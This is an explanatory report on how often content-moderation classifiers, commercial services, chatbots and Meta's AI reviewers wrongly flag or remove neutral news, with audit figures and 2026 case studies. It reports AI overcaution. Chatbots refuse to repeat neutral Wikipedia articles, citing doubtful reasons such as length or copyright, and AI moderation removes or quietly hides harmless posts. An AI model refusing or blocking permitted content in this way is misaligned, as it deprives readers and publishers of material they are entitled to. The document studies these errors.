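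The models also often gave the same answer under different rules. On conversations where the intent and guidance rules required opposite answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got both right only 7% of the time. Llama 3.1 flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under the guidance rule, though the question contains no guidance.

These figures depend on labels that GPT-4.1 helped to produce. The researchers had it score each text on six features, such as the author's approval of what the text describes, and then used the scores to calculate the correct answer under each rule. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority view matched the calculated answer in 82% of cases for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for guidance. The researchers note that excessive flagging could keep advertisers away from harmless content, but they did not test any advertiser's rules.

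### A separate threshold for each topic

A classifier that scores neutral religious news too high could use a higher threshold for flagging articles about religion than articles about sport. Prost and Beutel describe the general method of giving each group its own threshold so that the error rates match. They found it often impractical at Google because the company may not know which group a user belongs to. News publishers would not have this problem, since an article's topic is visible in its text.

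Suppose a publisher has 400 religion articles that people have judged neutral. It could run the classifier on all of them and set the threshold so that only the eight highest-scoring articles exceed it. The false-positive rate on this sample is then 2%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 4%. The publisher would also need to measure how much prejudice the higher threshold lets through, which requires many prejudiced articles about religion, and these are rare. Some stories, such as a planning dispute over a mosque, are both religious and political news, so someone has to decide which topic's threshold applies.

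No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested separate thresholds for news topics. Bluesky uses different thresholds for different kinds of harm in images, such as 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity, while people assign its labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's whole system made no wrong flags on random posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones, about three posts. The study didn't separate the effect of the strict thresholds from that of the human labels.

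### Abstaining and asking people

A classifier can also abstain when a text scores between two thresholds. It leaves texts below the lower threshold alone, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person for review. In a simpler version, a person reviews every flag.

In the invented example from earlier, the classifier flagged 540 religion articles, and 495 of those flags were wrong. If reviewers read all 540 and made the wrong decision 10% of the time, about 50 wrong flags would remain. The false-positive rate would fall from 10% to 1%, and precision would rise from 8.3% to 45%. But reviewers would also wrongly clear some prejudiced articles, so recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

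This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's. Reviewers who work from the same word list as the classifier, as Meta's did with the Turkish videos, may confirm most of the wrong flags. If they confirmed half, the false-positive rate would still be 5%.

People also disagree about the uncertain cases. Two of the researchers in the Bluesky study reviewed posts that Gemma 4 had labelled rude and Qwen 3.5 had labelled safe, and they agreed only 40% of the time on which model had made the better decision. It would be sensible to ask a person when two models disagree, but another person may give a different answer.

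Neither of the 2026 studies of platform rules tested what happens when people decide the doubtful posts. Majumdar and colleagues did have their models rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. In the study by Zhang, Peng and Loftin, the human annotators could answer "uncertain", but the models had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Meta re-checks some likely mistakes, but this is a company practice, not a controlled experiment.

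### The results compared

The table leaves out topic thresholds and human review because no controlled test of either on news appears to exist. Only the experiments by Kennedy and colleagues used newspaper articles, and only the Llama Guard test included posts from news organisations. The starting rates of wrong flags differ so much that a larger drop in one row doesn't mean that remedy works better.

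| Remedy | Study | Text | Change in wrong flags | Change in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral examples with group names | Dixon and colleagues | Constructed sentences | Spread between terms down 29% | Not given; AUC on comments 0.960 → 0.959 |
| Deleting group terms | Kennedy and colleagues | News articles; Gab posts for missed hatred | 22.2% → 10.2% | 33.2% → 39.9% |
| Weak penalty on group terms | Kennedy and colleagues | Same | 22.2% → 16.8% | 33.2% → 31.0% |
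| Strong penalty on group terms | Kennedy and colleagues | Same | 22.2% → 9.9%, but up on Gab | 33.2% → 30.6% |
| Use-and-mention instructions | Gligorić and colleagues | Hate speech and replies to it | 8.9% → 1.6% | 20.0% → 22.4% |
| Detailed rules, several models | Majumdar and colleagues | Random Bluesky posts | All flags roughly halved | Not given; F1 up by as much as 25% |
| Bluesky's rules for Llama Guard 4 | Majumdar and colleagues | Organisations' posts; random posts for missed cases | 15.3% → 4.5% | 58% → 50% |
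| Judging only the author's intent | Zhang, Peng and Loftin | Online comments | No earlier figure to compare | 38% to 75% missed, depending on the model |

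## Outside audits of systems in use

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect the classifiers they run, but an auditor can still test a classifier by sending it texts whose correct labels are already known and recording how it classifies them. Comparing the results with the correct labels gives a false-positive rate and a recall. Both figures apply only to the auditor's texts, which may differ greatly from what the system handles every day.

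An auditor can also collect texts that a system flagged in normal use and ask people to judge them again. This measures the system's precision on real material, but the auditor can't calculate a false-positive rate without knowing how many acceptable texts the system didn't flag. The method works only where a company makes its flagged texts public.

### Five commercial moderation services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five services that websites can pay for or use free to screen what people post. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four collections, each about half hateful:

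- Civil Comments contains online comments, averaging 48 words.
- HateXplain contains short posts that at least three people labelled.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts that often insult a group by implication.
- ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements about groups, many of them hateful without using slurs.

This table gives each service's false-positive rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
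|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

False positive rates depend about as much on the choice of texts as on the choice of service. Perspective API wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one collection and 42.3% in another. Its rate on ToxiGen was low, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts there. Its good result on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, since Jigsaw both built the service and published that collection. Google's service missed only 1.8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

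Some of the flags counted as false positives were probably correct. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 such flags from HateXplain and ToxiGen, and thought that 13% of Perspective API's flags and 10% of OpenAI's were on hateful texts. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%, depending on the service.

The audit's best evidence on reporting comes from the same reading. The researchers had a category for texts that describe hateful subjects, such as political events, without endorsing them. These made up 35% of the Google errors they read, 16% each for Amazon and Perspective API, 12% for OpenAI and 9% for Microsoft. Harmless texts that merely mentioned a group made up another 6% to 27%, depending on the service. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags a descriptive text.

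### Religious groups and Google's topic scores

The most extreme result concerns religion. ToxiGen had 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 hateful and 200 harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of them, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues put the service's highest false-positive rate for any group at 99%. Its rates were also very high for texts about disabled people.

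A likely explanation, which has little to do with prejudice, is that some of Google's sixteen scores only describe a text's subject. The researchers took the highest of the scores they judged relevant, and their table of hate speech categories lists all sixteen, including "Religion & belief", "Politics" and "Health". If they counted the topic scores, almost any text about Jewish people would be flagged for religion and many texts about disability for health.

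Other results fit this explanation. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong flag by masking words and measuring how the score changed. For Google, the words that contributed most included "hindu", "mormon", "christians", "weapon" and "tax". It would be normal for "tax" to raise a finance score, but it is odd for it to raise a hate speech score.

The researchers also ran a swap test with 34 pairs of words, such as "Muslim" and "Christian". They expected Google's service to score sentences about Muslims much higher than sentences about Christians and were puzzled when it didn't. A topic score for religion could explain this result, since it would be high for both. But the researchers may have excluded the topic scores when they matched categories to datasets, in which case Google's service did mistake neutral texts for hateful ones.

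The swap test found smaller effects in the other services. Averaged over all five, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42, "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Amazon's service had the strongest tendency to score sentences about Muslims and Jews higher, and OpenAI's had the weakest overall. Replacing "straight" or a similar word with "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, a much larger effect than that of any religious word.

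These figures describe services as they were in 2024. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI described its text-only moderation model as a legacy version and offered a newer one, but a later audit suggests that the general problem persisted. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested one traditional service and four built for generative AI. Taken together, the five were more likely to flag harmless texts related to identity groups than other harmless texts. Texts related to religions other than Christianity were more likely to be flagged as violent or hateful.

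### Chat messages on Twitch

On the live-streaming site Twitch, a tool called AutoMod holds back chat messages that it rates as unwanted and shows them to the channel's moderators. Streamers choose how strict it is. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested AutoMod in channels that only the researchers could see. One program sent messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third collected AutoMod's reasons for blocking the others. Twitch kept banning the programs, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts.

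The audit of AutoMod used over 107,000 comments from four collections, including SBIC and ToxiGen. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked 16% of the acceptable ones. The rate of wrongly blocked comments ranged from 2% on ToxiGen to 41% on DynaHate, a collection that its creators designed to fool hate speech classifiers. Nearly three-quarters of the wrongly blocked DynaHate comments contained profanity.

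AutoMod seems to react to offensive words much more than to the names of groups. ToxiGen consists largely of statements about groups, and AutoMod let almost all of them through, including 93% of the hateful ones. The researchers then replaced the group's name with a slur for the same group in 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod blocked all of them.

AutoMod is therefore more likely to block a quoted insult than a mention of a religion. The researchers had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences, some educational and some empowering, around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow such words in an empowering sense where the intent is clear.

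The audit's headline figure of 89.5% comes from sentences built around 20 phrases that the researchers chose because they were sensitive, so it is not AutoMod's false-positive rate on ordinary chat. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 200 sentences. If AutoMod reacts to a phrase, it will probably block every sentence that contains it. The result is good evidence that AutoMod rarely allows a sensitive phrase because the rest of the sentence is harmless, but weak evidence of how often such phrases come up.

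AutoMod also does not appear to consider the surrounding conversation. The researchers sent 100 hateful comments, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they sent the same comments again, mixed with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. If a viewer quoted a politician's insult in one message and objected to it in the next, the objection would presumably not affect whether AutoMod blocked the quote.

### Chatbots that refuse

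Chatbots don't visibly flag text, so auditors look for refusals. Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. They took most of the issues from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 topics that are heavily censored in China. Every two weeks, their system asks each chatbot to repeat the pages and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat".

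The average refusal rates for encyclopedia articles were low, at 1.2% to 3.9%, but refusals on political subjects sometimes changed suddenly. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel. In early September GPT-5 began refusing pages on medication abortion, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill on sending abortion pills by post. The researchers can't tell whether these events are connected. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, refused topics censored in China at high rates, while OpenAI's models did not.

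Models sometimes refuse to repeat a page for reasons that don't imply they classified it as hateful or biased. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages and gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of them. The researchers doubt this explanation, because the model repeated other pages that were longer and sometimes refused even after they had cut the text to its first 19,000 characters. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying, or dates later than the model's training data. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing its graphic descriptions of violence.

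A model may also repeat an article without refusing and still label it as biased when asked, as GPT-4o mini did with the drowning report. A refusal rate therefore measures how often a chatbot withholds neutral text for any reason, and can't be used as a false-positive rate for prejudice. Refusals are still a problem for readers who want a news summary.

Dai and colleagues also gave the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation service, which does return flags. They count a page as blocked in ChatGPT if the service flags it or the model refuses it. They don't count replies in which a model changes the text without notice or repeats only part of it, so the refusal rates understate how much text goes missing.

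Such tests may also understate what users experience because auditors usually query a model through its API, the interface for software developers, rather than the public website. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two in October 2025 using 100 sensitive statements and questions, a fifth of them about religion and a fifth about politics. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were restricted. Through the API, the figure was 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for GPT-5, compared with 18% for both websites.

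The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A separate classifier also found more restriction on the websites, but its figures were 82% and 58%. The language models acting as judges agreed with the human judges about which answer was more restricted in 14% to 49% of cases. The prompts were also very different from neutral news, ranging from a question about Tiananmen Square to "I hate Jews!", so many of the restrictions may have been appropriate.

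### A representative day of tweets

The collections used in the Twitch and commercial audits are about half hateful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful. India had the highest share, at 1.7%, and 41% of the hatred there was religious, mostly against Muslims.

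The researchers then tested open hate speech detectors, two small language models and Perspective API. They used average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful texts above others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the share of texts that are hateful. The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck's constructed sentences and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets. For English, Perspective API scored 95.1%, 58.9% and 10.1%, respectively.

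Some of that drop would happen with any detector, because precision falls when the base rate does. The detectors also wrongly gave high scores to tweets that were merely offensive, such as insults that target no group. These tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

Many of the high-scoring neutral tweets only mentioned hatred. In one, the writer asked whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'". Asking who said something is close to what a reporter does. Other neutral tweets would have been hateful with a few letters changed, and some were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. The researchers didn't count the tweets in each group, so HateDay confirms that detectors make this error on real text but doesn't measure how often.

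Under HateDay's annotation guidelines, attacks on political groups such as "Greens are vermin" count as hate speech. Political targets accounted for 66% of all hatred in the German sample. A detector built on a definition that excludes political groups would therefore miss tweets that are hateful by HateDay's standard, while a detector trained on HateDay would produce false positives under that other definition.

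Human review would help, but it would take a lot of work. With the best available detector, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones, or 5.1 million tweets a day in English. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

HateDay tests publicly available models, and Twitter's own system may have done better. HateDay's samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so the scores for individual countries are uncertain. The models it tests are now old, though GPT-5.1 still flagged a great many harmless tweets in the 2026 study of a single day's tweets.

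### Facebook's search for political advertisements

Facebook asked advertisers to declare political ads and also screened for undeclared ones. In 2018 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that this screening was catching news sites. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues later measured its errors in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). They examined 4.2 million political and 29.6 million other ads from more than 215,000 advertisers, and reassessed the ones Facebook had made decisions about.

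The radio station Michigan Public (2021) reported that 55% of the undeclared advertisements Facebook detected as political in the United States were not political. These false positives annoyed advertisers. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more political advertisements than it detected. The missed advertisements did not appear in Facebook's public archive, as Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* points out, so these errors hid political spending.

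The 55% is the share of flags that were wrong, as in the chess study, though Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, called it a "very high false positive rate". The false-positive rate, which is the share of non-political advertisements that were flagged, must have been far lower. The researchers' samples of misclassified advertisements come from a set of 189,000, collected between July 2020 and February 2021. Even if Facebook had wrongly flagged all 189,000, that would be about 0.6% of the 29.6 million non-political advertisements.

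The wrongly labelled examples in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* include a Las Vegas car dealer's invitation to look at new models, a marketplace seller's ad with no text, and an ad from the news app SmartNews with a local headline about 11 new Covid-19 cases in Madison County. The headline is neutral reporting, but the pandemic was also a political subject in the winter of 2020, and a classifier trained on political ads could easily have associated the case count with politics.

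The advertising audit tested how well Facebook detected a topic, politics, rather than prejudice, so it shows only how badly a large company's classifier could handle politics at the time. Meta has since described a phased move to more advanced AI systems for enforcing its content rules. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit, so there is no comparable error rate for Facebook's current systems.

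### Hardly any news in the tests

Headlines appear in these audits only by accident, as in the SmartNews advertisement. The audits tested the commercial services, AutoMod and the HateDay models on comments, posts or tweets, and ToxiGen's texts average 18 words. The Wikipedia pages are the closest to news in tone, but the audits tested them only on chatbots and one moderation service.

Long articles could be wrongly flagged more often than short ones because they are checked in pieces. OpenAI advises customers to split long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy, so a 9,000-character news feature would need at least five. If the service wrongly flagged 5.6% of neutral chunks, its false positive rate on ToxiGen, and its errors were independent, about a quarter of neutral features of that length would have at least one flagged chunk. Hartmann and colleagues note that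 OpenAI doesn't explain what a customer should do when the service flags only one chunk.

An audit with real articles would be cheap. At the prices Hartmann and colleagues list, sending 1,000 articles of 4,000 characters each would cost about $4 with Amazon's service and $20 with Google's. OpenAI's service is free. The main expense would be paying people to read the articles first and agree on which ones are neutral.

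## Platforms' own error figures and documented cases

Unlike outside auditors, a platform has records of which posts it removed and which it left up. It can therefore draw a random sample of its removals, have people judge them again and calculate its precision. It could also sample neutral news posts about religion or politics and count how many it had removed. Meta publishes an overall precision figure, but no error rate for news.

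### Meta's count of its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it had made the month before may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day, and the estimate excluded its actions against large-scale spam. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and describes how the company responded. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report a post before it acted.

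Meta says these steps halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

These percentages measure the number of mistakes, which falls when a company removes fewer posts, even if its judgement hasn't improved. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta removed 7.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million a year later, a fall of 54%. If precision on hateful conduct had stayed the same, wrong removals would also have fallen by 54%. This comparison is rough because Meta's reported halving of mistakes covers only the United States and a shorter period. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) says Meta's changes of January 2025 also affected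 how it assesses and reports hate speech, so figures from before and after may not be comparable.

The fall matters to publishers whatever caused it, since they benefit from avoiding a removal whether or not classifiers have improved. But it doesn't show that the remaining classifiers are any more accurate on news.

Meta published the first worldwide figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It said that more than 90% of the posts it removed from Facebook, and more than 87% of those it removed from Instagram, had broken its rules. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that this meant over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram. The total is about 570,000 a day.

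"One in ten" and "less than one in a thousand" are both measures of the same errors. One in ten is the share of removals that were wrong. Less than one in a thousand is the share of all posts that were wrongly removed, which is close to a false-positive rate because nearly everything people post is acceptable.

Both figures are averages over every subject, so the error rate for news could be much higher without noticeably changing them. Meta said only that people posted "hundreds of billions" of items that quarter. Suppose the total was 200 billion, including 200 million items of neutral news about religion and politics, and Meta wrongly removed 1% of that news. That rate would be nearly 40 times the average, but those two million posts would make up only 4% of all wrong removals and lower overall precision by less than half a percentage point. The two news figures, 200 million and 1%, are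 invented for this example.

Since then, precision has improved on Instagram but barely on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a bug that very briefly more than doubled false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so the share of Instagram removals that were mistaken fell from about 13% to about 8%.

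### Errors that the precision figure leaves out

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company gets these numbers. Reviewers check samples of posts that Meta has acted on and decide whether each one broke its policies. Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The measure covers most of Meta's enforcement actions.

The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so the measure mostly picks up posts that a classifier or a person misread and misses neutral reporting that Meta removed because a rule was too broad or a word list was wrong. While Meta banned nearly all uses of "shaheed" for people on its list of dangerous individuals, removing a news report that broke the ban would have counted as correct. The removals of Turkish outlets' videos of the İmamoğlu confrontation would probably have counted as correct too, because several human reviewers had confirmed them.

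Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, note in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who produce a platform's quality figure share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. If the rulebook is wrong, the figure will not show the error.

### Language models take over reviewing

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years. It listed promising early tests, in which one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the listed tests concerned hate speech or news.

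By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

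The claim of 13% fewer errors doesn't specify the kind of error, and only wrong removals hurt neutral reporting. In the invented example below, human reviewers catch 700 of the 1,000 violating posts in a batch and wrongly remove 100 acceptable ones. The other two columns show what language models might do on the same batch if both of Meta's claims were true.

| | Human reviewers | Models, if "errors" means wrong removals | Models, if "errors" means both kinds |
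|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 700 | 770 | 770 |
| Violating posts missed | 300 | 230 | 230 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 100 | 87 | 118 |
| All errors | 400 | 317 | 348 |

In the last column, the models make 13% fewer errors in total but wrongly remove 18% more acceptable posts, because they improve only by missing fewer violations. Meta's later wording, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content", fits the middle column better but doesn't settle which column is correct.

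The 13% figure is also an average, and Meta hasn't said which topics or languages it covers. Models could do much better than human reviewers on spam and nudity, which are common, and worse on reports about religious conflict, which are rare, and still be 13% better overall. The comparison with human reviewers also doesn't measure the accuracy of the classifiers that select posts for review.

The models may also have learned some of the human reviewers' errors. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained them partly on past human decisions in appeals. If reviewers regularly upheld the removal of a certain kind of news report, a model trained on their decisions would probably do the same. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

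Some employees disagree with Meta about how well its AI moderation works. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that one insider said the models still remove harmless posts or quietly hide them from other users. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a harsher account that employees gave *The Guardian* in November 2026. They said that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some of the teams that used to fix such errors had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and that users whose posts were wrongly removed found it harder to get help. Meta replied by repeating the 13% figure and pointing out that users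 can appeal.

The employees gave impressions rather than counts, and they may judge the new system harshly because colleagues lost their jobs to it. Still, both accounts could be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average but more in Turkish or Arabic. Meta's statement that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online is about coverage, not accuracy. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing the error rate for each language.

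### What European law makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report any use of automated moderation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). They must also report how many complaints users made about moderation decisions and how many decisions they reversed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

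Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy. The everyday meaning is nearly useless here, because if one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is right 99.9% of the time. A company could also define accuracy as the share of removals not successfully appealed, which would count every unchallenged mistake as correct.

Until recently, each company also chose its own reporting format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a common, machine-readable template that companies first used for reports due in February 2026. The template has fields for precision and recall as well as accuracy, which removes some of the ambiguity, but each company still decides which removals were right.

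*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first harmonized transparency reports from the eight largest social media platforms, covering July to December 2025. Every platform's report had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave their metrics by language. Some figures were implausible. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

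Platforms must also send the EU a short record, called a statement of reasons, for each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent 630 million of them for those six months. The records contain only metadata, and outsiders can't link them to particular posts or users, so they can't be used to measure how often platforms remove news. The reports and the database categorize decisions by the alleged violation, such as cyber violence or a scam, and have no category for news reporting. Even a platform that followed every instruction would therefore not reveal how often it wrongly removes news.

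### Appeals as a remedy and as evidence

Appeals are the main remedy for a wrong removal. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act came into force, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. Users who are still unhappy can go to independent dispute settlement bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

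The 30% isn't the share of all decisions that were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, which pushes the figure up. Many others with a good case never appeal.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that successful appeals are nevertheless useful as a minimum. If a platform reverses a removal after looking again at the same post under the same rules, it has conceded a mistake. The number of mistakes must then be at least as large as the number of such reversals, however few people appeal. Some reversals are not real concessions, because the reviewer made an error or the user supplied new evidence. With D for the number of removals, R for the number reversed and ε for the share of reversals that are not real concessions:

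Share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R ÷ D

One paper gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and has promised that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong. The reversals are 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of them were not genuine admissions of error. This calculation requires no sample of posts and doesn't depend on whether the people who appeal are typical. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on data.

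The method could be useful for news because it is meant for one narrow group of decisions at a time, such as one policy area in one language and country. A platform could narrow the group further to posts by news publishers and calculate a minimum error rate from records it already holds. A low result would not prove that errors are rare, since publishers may not have appealed. The method would also miss posts removed under a bad rule, because it doesn't count a reversal that follows a rule change as a concession. Meta, for example, restored the Turkish videos after deciding that the phrase should never have been on its slur list.

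Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives another reason to discount some reversals. The company restores posts that it removed by mistake, but it also restores posts whose "circumstances change". It sometimes restores posts without an appeal.

The independent bodies handle far fewer disputes than the platforms do. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It accepts disputes about posts, pages and accounts that a platform has removed or suspended in the previous six months, and about posts that a platform has left up. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews that it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Its most prominent finding was that platforms had left up hate speech that broke their own policies, which is the opposite error to over-flagging.

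Software is also replacing the people who review appeals. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to another AI system. Meta had said in its March announcement that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. If the second system learned from the same decisions as the first, it is likely to repeat some of the same mistakes, so its rejection of an appeal would be weaker evidence than a person's that the removal was right.

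### A second look before removal

An appeal begins only after a platform has acted on a post. Most people read a news report within a day or two, so a correction a week later is of little use. Meta therefore also tries to catch likely mistakes before it acts. Two schemes, cross-check and Dynamic Multi-Review, give some posts further review beyond the first decision.

There is little evidence of how well extra layers of review work for news. Meta introduced them in early 2025 at the same time as it raised thresholds and switched classifiers off, so the fall in US mistakes can't be credited to any one of these steps. Appeals and restored posts also fell, but that could happen either because Meta made fewer mistakes or because it removed less.

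A second reviewer helps most when the first one misread the post, not when both follow the same faulty word list, as happened with the Turkish videos.

### Election cases in autumn 2026

The Turkish removals are known in detail because the Oversight Board published its findings. Most wrong removals leave no such record, and the best-documented recent errors affected political campaigns, which have lawyers and an audience. The two cases below show how hard it is to find out what went wrong inside a platform, though neither involved neutral reporting.

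On October 10, 2026, two weeks before Brazil's presidential runoff, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited comments whose meaning Meta's automatic translation had reversed. "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which means "Flávio, future prisoner!!", had become "Flávio future president!!" The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

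On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000). Four days later the court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

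Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors had differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said it had also been treated unfairly. Lula won the runoff on October 25, and in early November the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

No public information shows whether a classifier's reading of Lula's posts caused the restrictions, and a mistranslation is not itself a flag. The two-hour review could still suit news publishers, but Meta offered it to two presidential campaigns under threat of a fine, and offering it to every newspaper would be a much larger job.

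In the other case, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the American protest coalition No Kings at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, at the height of the coalition's national day of action to encourage early voting. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but its administrators could not get into it for several hours.

Wallace reports that the Meta executive Andy Stone first attributed the suspension to a surge in posts, shares or comments. A day later, Stone said instead that network security systems had detected a tool based on the chatbot Claude reading profiles and posts. Under both explanations, the system reacted to the account's activity, not the content of its posts. A record of only the first explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. A Senate candidate in Florida also lost a Facebook or Instagram page that autumn, and Meta again blamed its systems.

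Cases like these show that an error can happen, but not how often it does. They are also a biased sample, because an error is documented only if someone notices it, complains and gets the attention of a court, a journalist or an oversight body. A president's campaign can do that within days, but a small religious newspaper whose report is removed may receive only a notice that it broke a rule. If Meta shows the report to fewer people instead of removing it, the editors may never find out.

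## Lost advertising for publishers

An article may earn less when an advertising filter flags it, but the publisher gets no notice, whereas a platform usually notifies a user when it removes a post.

### How a filter handles a news page

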